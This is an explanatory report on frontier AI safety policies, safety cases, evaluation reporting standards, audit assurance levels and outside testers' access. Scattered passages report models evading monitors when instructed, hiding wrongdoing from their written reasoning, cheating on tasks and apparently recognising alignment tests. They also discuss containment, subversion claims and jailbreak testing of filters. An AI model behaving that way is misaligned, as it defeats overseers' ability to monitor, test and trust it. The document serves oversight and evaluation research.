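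Leading AI companies publish frontier safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as protocols for keeping risk "at an acceptable level". METR introduced the idea in 2023. A typical policy names a dangerous capability, and if tests show that a model has it, the company must add safeguards before going further.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

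Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessments, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' tracker of company policies, gives the current wording, under which a model reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

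In September 2026, each company applied its thresholds to new models:

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Finding in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Reached by GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known weapons | Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated as having reached it |
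| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish | Not reached by Claude Mythos 5.1 |

The wording of each threshold affects how testable it is. OpenAI can run Astra without human help and see whether it breaks in. CB-1 is about what people can do with a model's help, so the best evidence would come from an uplift study. CB-2 is about replacing the world's best specialists, and only a few people could judge whether a model has done that.

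OpenAI reached its finding in two steps. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It treated this doubt as enough reason to tighten security and pause internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls. By 1 September, it had more evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. To guard against contamination, OpenAI built another test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws while working on it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

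One browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, so the experts had to extrapolate. Their extrapolation was cautious, because the finding brought stricter safeguards. The judgement that those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is easier to challenge, because it allowed the release. OpenAI reported Astra's refusal rate and its behaviour in the traps, but not what refusal rate would have been too low. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Someone who interpreted "sufficiently" more strictly could have delayed the release on the same facts.

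Anthropic also takes a cautious approach to CB-1, saying it treats Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same protections as Opus 5. Whether a model has reached CB-2 is harder to decide. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 in June, it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 with both automated tests and tests run by people, and again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, found no automated CB-2 test newer than a May test on designing RNA sequences.

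An earlier version of CB-2 referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model could plausibly do that without being able to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic says the new wording clarifies the threshold without changing its substance. OpenAI may change its wording too. It said in August that it was rewriting its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). There are good reasons to revise a threshold that testers find unclear, but when a company writes the threshold, runs the tests and can revise the text between models, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision clarifies the threshold or weakens it.

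Anthropic has also moved away from single thresholds. The third version of its policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, as *Section 2* of the same set of notes explains. One reason is that leading models get top marks on many of the concrete tests. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded from such an assessment that catastrophic risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a policy built on flexibility and a "strong argument" requires the public to trust the company. He reads it as a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time. An overall assessment can include evidence that a checklist would miss, but the developer needs to publish its argument so that others can challenge it.

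### Safety cases for AI

A safety case would provide such an argument. On 29 September 2026, after several incidents with its agents, OpenAI proposed guidelines for documenting the risks of training a frontier model. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and not internal use or public release.

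The proposal combines three kinds of technical evidence. Alignment evidence should show that training doesn't reward cheating, and developers should track whether models recognise tests. Containment evidence should show that the model can't leave its sandbox, and developers should have other models attack the sandbox to find gaps. Monitoring should catch a harmful action quickly enough to pause the run, and developers should store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter. The proposal also requires staff to write down how the plan might fail, senior leaders to approve it, and somebody to list the risks that remain.

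In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. The first objection applies to safety cases in general, since an argument can seem complete and still omit the hazard that matters. The second is easy to fix, and a shared definition of an incident would make companies' records comparable.

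By November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to release. That month it also engaged outside assessors, including the evaluation company Apollo Research. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess about whether models could covertly work against their developers. Together they make a small example of how a safety case hangs together:

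| Claim | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | A grader that gave high marks for hidden cheating |
| Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out | Signs that the model recognises the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | Activity that nobody monitored |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A model that leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning |

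The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors can't detect subversion, an empty incident log is weak evidence that none occurred. OpenAI's own findings on Astra weaken the fourth claim, at least for a model instructed to evade the monitors. On the second claim, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in internal use that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and then restored limited access.

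The main attraction of a safety case is that a reader can do all this without knowing any of the probabilities. But a reviewer who is confident in each part can overlook how much doubt remains about the whole. If an argument needs four independent claims to be true, a reviewer who is 95 per cent sure of each should be only about 81 per cent sure of the conclusion. Extra layers of protection increase confidence, but only if they fail independently. If two such layers each catch nine out of ten harmful actions, one in 100 gets through. A model skilled enough to deceive its monitor may also be the one most likely to find a hole in the sandbox, in which case more than one in 100 will get through.

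### What a standard can settle

A standard could make these verdicts much less vague. It could specify the test method, including the budget and number of runs in tests for Critical cyber capability. It could also define terms, so that "many hardened systems" means at least five from a published list, and specify the evidence, such as an uplift study for any claim about novices or the number of tests behind any claim that a model never misbehaved. OpenAI wants international standards to do part of this. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company thinks they could supply shared definitions of good evidence and baselines for the rigour of safeguards.

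OpenAI has gone further and suggested common limits on capability. On 30 November it proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of agreed thresholds. The first threshold would depend on how reliably developers can monitor a model (summarised in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). OpenAI would measure capability using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other evaluations.

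Agreeing on such a measure would take technical work. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity would at best show how capable a model is, and Yu and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly estimate the risk of harm in use.

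Technical work cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. IEC 61508, UL 4600 and ISO 14971 all leave that choice to others, although each is backed by years of engineering practice. Two reviewers may agree that a release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster, yet one may approve it to benefit medical research and the other refuse. OpenAI says society should decide how far AI may surpass human abilities, but its proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

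At present, the developer usually decides whether a model is safe enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review that judgement, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Under an earlier OpenAI blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but would not approve or block a release. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes a reader who found it unclear what would happen if a test suggested that a model was too dangerous.

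The US government has taken over part of the decision on models' hacking ability. Under an executive order of June 2026, officials measure this ability against a classified threshold. If a model exceeds the threshold, developers who take part can be asked to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and rules on which models cross it. It proposes that outside research centres check the assessments while government agencies keep the final say. Outside checks would make errors easier to catch, but the public still wouldn't know where the threshold is set.

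### Whether to set a number

Some of this could change if governments stated the acceptable risk as a number, as they do in other safety-critical fields. Supporters can point out that every release already means accepting some risk, and that words such as "very low" don't show how much. Two people may agree on "very low" when one means 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in a million. Regulators could also divide a numerical limit among companies. If a government accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an AI-caused disaster and five companies were at the frontier, each might be allowed 1 in 50,000.

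The usual reply is that nobody can yet estimate such probabilities. Showing a rate below 1 in 50,000 a year would take 150,000 company-years without a disaster, by the rule of three. The alternative is to build the estimate from parts, as nuclear engineers do. Suppose there are 10 serious attempts a year to make a biological weapon with AI, 1 in 10 gets past the safeguards, and 1 in 100 of those succeeds. Multiplying these figures gives 0.01 disasters a year, or one a century. But if each of the three figures could be ten times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere from one disaster in 100,000 years to ten a year. The government's limit falls inside that range, so the same estimate could support approval or refusal.

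Critics also fear that a precise number would look more scientific than it is, and that companies would choose the assumptions that let them pass. These are strong objections to using a number as the sole test for rare catastrophes, but weaker ones for everyday hazards, where failures are common enough to count. AILuminate already sets an absolute limit for its top grade, and a regulator could set one for self-harm answers.

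For rare catastrophes, a numerical risk limit could still guide the choice of thresholds and safeguards, even if nobody could measure compliance directly. Applying it would also show which part of the risk estimate is weakest. Uplift studies can narrow the estimate of how likely an attempt is to succeed, and red-teaming can give some idea of how many attempts get past the safeguards, but neither can show how many people are seriously trying. Intelligence agencies may know more about that than any developer, which is a practical reason not to leave the whole calculation to the companies.

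## Reporting results so that others can judge them

To challenge a developer's judgement that a model is safe enough, outsiders need to see the evidence behind it. Reporting standards require testers to disclose that evidence but leave them free to design the test. In medicine, for example, the CONSORT guidelines list what a paper on a clinical trial should contain, whichever drug the trial tested.

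AI developers publish most of their safety results in model reports, also called model cards or system cards, which have no common format. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counted 947 different section names across the reports it analysed. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of those names.

### What STREAM requires

STREAM is a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published the first version in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming or uplift studies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

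| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the ability and how; which scores would show that the model has or lacks it; a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions; who wrote the answer key; how far the graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested; which safeguards were on; the prompts, tools and limits |
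| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores; their uncertainty; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How well human experts did and in what conditions, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what would have changed it; how long staff had to review the results; any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply to tests graded by humans and three to tests graded by a model. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23 criteria.

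On each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting the minimum, one point for also including all or most of the details listed for full credit, and otherwise nothing. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. The information must be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. A developer can leave out dangerous details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body.

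McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They chart the criteria separately, which is more informative than a total score. A report earns as many points for stating the number of questions as for stating which results would have changed its conclusion, though the second is far more useful to a reader deciding whether to trust that conclusion.

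The standard includes a model example for each criterion, and a few of them concern an invented AI model called Apex 2.7. One example reports scores under three sets of conditions:

| Conditions | Average score (95% confidence interval) | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% (42.1–52.5) | 68.8% |
| Extra scaffolding | 52.6% (47.9–57.3) | 71.2% |
| Extra scaffolding, higher limits, best of five answers | 63.7% (58.9–68.5) | 81.9% |

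In another example, the developer says in advance that a score below 60 per cent would be strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. If the same threshold applied to these results, the first row would support that conclusion and the last would not. A developer that published only the first row would report a true score, but readers would not learn that a determined user could get much better results from the model.

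There appears to be no later version of STREAM and no edition for another risk, although McCaslin and colleagues think STREAM would be fairly easy to extend to hacking or AI self-improvement. Other groups have written separate guides. For example, IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a single format for reporting the risks of models that developers use internally. The format is meant to satisfy three regulatory frameworks, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

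### Three model reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard, which all three researchers had helped to write. The companies published their reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what developers disclosed without it.

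For most tests, two of the three researchers scored each criterion separately and recorded their reasons. All three then met to resolve disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Only one researcher did the initial scoring of the Gemini report. Before settling the scores, the researchers invited the companies' safety teams to object.

The o3 report met at least the minimum on 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but on only 8 of the 22 that applied to a set of long questions about biological risk. The Claude report's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from all three reports, they found 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly satisfied, 8 of them fully. Developers could therefore improve their reports considerably by copying one another.

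Some omissions affected what readers would conclude. The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor o1 a score of 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test. It said that models had to choose a single answer, but not that this format might hide a difference between them. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, where a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 35 per cent. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. That comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test.

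None of the three reports met even the minimum on seven criteria. Three of these omissions stand out:

- **Sample questions.** The Claude report described a private benchmark of 33 questions on biological weapons without showing one. A reader couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for plans.
- **Elicitation.** The reports gave some basic information, but too little for readers to judge whether better prompts or tools would have raised the scores.
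- **Results that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but did not say what combination of results would have led it to a higher risk rating.

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have feared revealing dangerous information, contaminating their tests or giving away commercial secrets. Publishing a single redacted question would carry little risk of any of these. A public list of results that would raise concern is harder to write, especially for a company that bases its judgement on an overall assessment. Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative list that the company can later revise.

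These three reports were among the most detailed of their time. A late-2025 table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covers eight developers. It lists no chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, and lists Meta as having mentioned such tests without describing its methods. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have entries for tests of whether a model can do AI research by itself.

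Nobody appears to have published a STREAM score for a 2026 system card, so it is unclear how many of these gaps developers have closed. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports had become more detailed.

### Evaluation Cards

STREAM depends on developers to fill in a template and on reviewers to read the result. Forms of this kind have rarely caught on, so the system described in *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collects published results automatically and shows readers what is missing. Released in June 2026, it covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, and includes AI benchmarks in general, not only safety tests.

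The system traces each score to the exact measurement behind it. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in a subset called MATH-500, as published by one testing company. It also shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports agree. It doesn't give grades. Researchers can see each missing setting, and policymakers get a plain-language summary.

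Ghosh and colleagues found three main gaps:

- **Settings.** For 96.5 per cent of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting was missing. Where a developer and an outside tester had reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of these settings on average and developers none.
- **Documentation.** The median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the information that the system looks for.
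- **Independent reports.** Only one party had reported results for 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark. In the 181 cases where the system could compare several organisations on the same measure, 94 had scores that differed by more than its 5 per cent threshold.

These figures describe what the system could collect, which may be less than developers have published. A setting reported in a PDF counts as missing if it never reached any of the databases that supply the system. The documentation figure has a similar weakness. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the catalogue the system uses, so the median benchmark had none. Still, a reader who looks up a score in the same databases will find the same gaps.

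More complete reports might not lead to better judgements. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, calls for studies of whether readers of short and long reports can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims. Ghosh and colleagues' interviewees liked the team's system, but how well people use it has not yet been tested systematically.

### Openness and hazard

A report on a model's dangerous abilities can help an attacker, either by including a working recipe or by revealing that the model is worth trying. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which reflects discussions among AI companies and outside experts, divides information into three tiers. The public gets the general method, the main findings and redacted sample tasks. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, also get detailed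 threat models and methods. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets go only to those who need them to reduce the risk. Under this approach, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute started from the opposite presumption in July 2026. In the guidance published by ISED, evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default and withhold only selected details, chiefly hazardous data, methods of attack and test questions that could end up in training data. They should also disclose any conflicts of interest. The institute has three audiences too: the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer. In practice, the two approaches and STREAM differ most on elicitation:

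| Information | STREAM | Frontier Model Forum | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample question | Public, with dangerous parts removed | Public, with dangerous parts removed | Description of the data, possibly with invented examples |
| Ordinary prompts, tools and settings | Public in detail | Details for trusted networks | Public in detail |
| Ways round the safeguards | Public account of the effort; methods may go to an independent body | Private until fixed or for a set time, such as 12 months | Trusted bodies and the developer |

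The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted elicitation methods to be public, but there was no consensus. It suggests that developers could at least publish how many hours they spent on elicitation. That would help readers see when a developer had made little effort, though 200 hours of poor prompting could still fail to reveal a model's abilities.

The Forum also lets researchers disclose more or less depending on the result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, they may publish little more than its risk level. Some of the Forum's experts want more disclosure when a developer claims that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, and they have a good case. Such a claim supports releasing the model, so readers need enough detail to judge whether the tester tried hard enough. A failed attempt also usually gives an attacker less to copy.

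When a developer withholds information, readers can't tell whether it was hazardous or merely embarrassing. A statement from an independent body helps if that body saw the full evidence, which requires confidential access.

### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose a model report contains this sentence: "Extensive testing showed that the model remains below expert level in virology and poses no serious biological risk." Under STREAM, the developer would have to write something closer to this:

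> We tested whether the model could help a novice to grow a known virus by explaining why laboratory steps had failed, which our advisers consider a common obstacle. The test cannot show whether a novice could carry out the advice. It had 120 equally weighted multiple-choice questions, with answers written by two virologists and checked by two others. Appendix A has a typical question and answer, with the virus's name removed. We tested the released version of the model with its safeguards off and web search on, and it refused no questions. Appendix B has the prompts, settings and limits. Over five runs the model averaged 61 per cent (95% confidence interval 54 to 68), with a best run of 64. Without web search it averaged 55. Twelve virologists from four universities, whom we paid by the hour, averaged 70 per cent (62 to 78) on the same questions. They had six hours and web search but no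 AI, and most used at least five hours. Before testing, we told a government institute that a score below 50 would count as strong evidence against the ability, and that 70 or more would raise our risk rating. The model scored between the two, so we cannot rule the ability out and have added stricter safeguards. Staff had ten working days to review the results. Two of seven reviewers wanted the higher rating now, and senior management considered their objections. We expect better prompts to add about five points within six months, and our next model to reach 70.

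The first half of the original sentence was accurate, since 61 is less than 70. But with these intervals, the nine-point gap could be chance, and the developer's own limits don't support "no serious biological risk". The longer version takes about half a page, and most of it is facts the testers would already have. This fits McCaslin and colleagues' aim of adding little to the work of a careful evaluation.

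### Whether it was the right test

A report could satisfy all of STREAM's criteria even if the test was badly chosen. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. In the rewritten example, the model might do well on the virologists' questions and still give novices bad advice, as models did in the 2025 laboratory trial. A virologist who read the sample question could raise this objection, but only further research could show how much it matters.

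STREAM also applies only to the tests that a developer chooses to report. According to the Future of Life Institute's table, Anthropic ran no chemical tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers would learn nothing about chemical risks from even a perfect account of the biological tests. They also couldn't tell whether the developer had run a test but left it out, unless the developer had registered its plans beforehand.

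*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which a company discloses figures that look reassuring but have little to do with safety. Longer templates could make this easier, because a developer can fill them with accurate details of an easy test. McCaslin and colleagues tried to discourage empty answers by asking specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid reporting formats can encourage gaming, and wants templates to stay flexible. Neither specific questions nor flexible templates let a reader check whether the reported scores are true. Someone with enough access would have to run the test again.

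## Who may test, with what access and independence

An outside tester who repeats a developer's test can check its scores, but this gives little assurance if the developer chooses the tester, the timing and what to publish. Suppose a developer hires five testers to look for a dangerous ability that its model has, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If they work independently, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will miss it. If the developer then publishes only that tester's report, it will mislead readers, even though all five followed a sound procedure.

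### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how much an outsider can conclude from different amounts of access. Miles Brundage used to lead policy work at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit institute (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). Some of his co-authors work for organisations that test models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they could benefit from more auditing.

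In the paper's sense, an audit covers more than a test. The auditor uses non-public information to verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compares its practices with relevant standards. There are four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it takes on trust | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited (usually a few weeks) | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; the model's reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | The system has no glaring problems |
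| 2, moderate (months) | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules in the areas examined |
| 3, high (years) | The full workings of every model; training data; any process or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There are no large hidden training runs, and most concealment would come to light |
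| 4, very high (continuous) | All of this, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Well-studied cryptography is sound, and nobody has a completely new way to evade checks | Even deliberate deception would come to light quickly |

The assurance level describes how far to trust the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

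Higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, a company's chat product may be well protected while its staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. If thieves can copy that model's weights, the filters on the public product won't limit how they use it.

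The paper puts the best current practice at level 1 and counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach it. In December 2025, most outside testers still had the same access as ordinary users. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

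Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. With heavy investment they might become feasible in 2027, though the paper calls the timing uncertain for both levels. The main obstacle is that an auditor at these levels must know that nothing important is missing from the evidence. That is hard to establish when an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

Cost also rises with each level. The paper's very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for levels 3 and 4. Even level 2 would probably cost less than the $1.9 million laboratory trial of 2025.

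### One safeguard claim at two levels

Suppose a company claims that its filter stops people from using its model to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An auditor at level 1 has three weeks to test this through an API. With the filter off, the model writes working ransomware, which confirms that it has the capability the filter is meant to block. With the filter on, the auditor's team tries several hundred requests and some known jailbreaks, and none produces working ransomware.

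The auditor can then report that it found no way past the filter in three weeks. It has to take the company's word that customers get the same filter, with the same settings, in every product, and that the company has disclosed the bypasses it knows about.

At level 2, the auditor has months. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests and removes each safeguard in turn to see which one provides the protection. It checks that the audited model's statistical signatures match those of the model customers use. It also reads release checklists and incident records, and interviews engineers about what they do in practice.

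This work might reveal that large customers can turn the filter off, or that engineers relaxed it after complaints about false alarms and nobody repeated the tests. A level 1 auditor would probably miss both problems. A level 2 auditor that finds no such problems can report that the filter works as described in the products it sampled, but it can't rule out a product that the company deliberately hid. No audit at either level can show that the filter will stop an attack nobody has invented yet.

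Either conclusion could be outdated within days if the company changes the filter. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically after a material change. There is no consensus yet on which changes count as material.

### What "appropriate" access means

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code says that this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but not what a tester should receive in each case. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose an access level for each phrase:

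| Access level | What the tester can do | Information from the developer | Phrase in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning or with safeguards off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | "Best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see the probability of each word and train the model further on the tester's own data | Substantial, such as evaluation methods and how well the filters perform | "The state of the art" | A model with a significant jump in capability |
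| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal states | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | "More innovative" | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

This is the researchers' reading of the code, and they expect its meaning to change as practice improves. Because the code gives the three phrases as alternatives, a developer could argue that black-box access is always enough. The terms also need shared definitions, since Charnock and colleagues count the model's raw scores for each possible next word as grey-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include them at assurance level 1.

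More access reduces false negatives, cases in which a tester misses a dangerous ability. A tester who can use only the public product may see only refusals. With the safeguards off, the tester can see answers that would have been blocked, but may still miss rare ones. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who samples 300 answers has a 74 per cent chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the tester can calculate that answer's probability directly, but only if the tester has thought of the answer in advance. Further training can also bring out abilities that the model's safety training had suppressed.

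Access to a model's reasoning can change how a tester interprets a good result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring, but the answers alone could not show whether it recognised that its alignment was being tested. Its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it did in 52 per cent of the samples, compared with none in a control condition.

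More access can also reduce false positives, in which testers overestimate a dangerous ability. Testers with more time can repeat surprising results and look for mistakes. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered it to about 6 after human reviewers found that some successes came from cheating. But grey-box access can also create false positives. If a tester trains a model on specialist data, the model may learn something new, and its score would then overstate what an ordinary user could get from it.

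Time affects both kinds of error. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, which is longer but still half the period in the code. Longer access also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one tested.

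Deep access also creates security risks. A tester with access to a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and a leaked list of weaknesses in a filter would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, limiting each tester to the information it needs, or having testers work on site.

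Testers also need to keep their tests private, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them, which would ruin the test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect testers' privacy especially poorly. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried secure hardware that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

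### Who sets the terms

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which gives the developers' own account, describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claim with their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. A biologist, for example, might check whether a developer's questions test the skills needed to make a weapon or only general microbiology.

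OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Its 2026 playbook is mostly about method. In it, OpenAI asks testers to state which claim a test supports, choose a harness that suits the claim, and report their checks for cheating, refusals and faulty questions. OpenAI also asks those who measure its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. The playbook sets no terms for payment, independence or the right to publish.

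AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a body for third-party evaluators. As Brundage and Charnock's papers describe it, it sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. The four sets of terms differ most on these points:

| Source | Scope | Access | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety claims about a model; excludes broader audits | The minimum information necessary | No rule, but a call for sustainable funding | Rules for sharing findings left to future work |
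| OpenAI | Capabilities, safeguards and OpenAI's own methods | Models ready for release by default; more when a test needs it | Offered to all testers; never depends on the result | OpenAI reviews and approves it |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators choose their own methods | Enough to assess the features being tested | Never depends on the result; evaluators disclose financial dependence | Evaluators disclose any limits on it |
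| Brundage and colleagues | The whole company | Deeper at each assurance level | As in AEF-1, with limits on reliance on one client | A public summary that the auditor confirms is fair |

The Forum and Brundage's team also disagree about who counts as independent. The Forum's report allows a developer's own staff to do some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently separate from the teams that do the regular testing. Brundage's team considers such staff too close to the company to give credible assurance. The Forum lets developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deep the outsiders' assessments should go.

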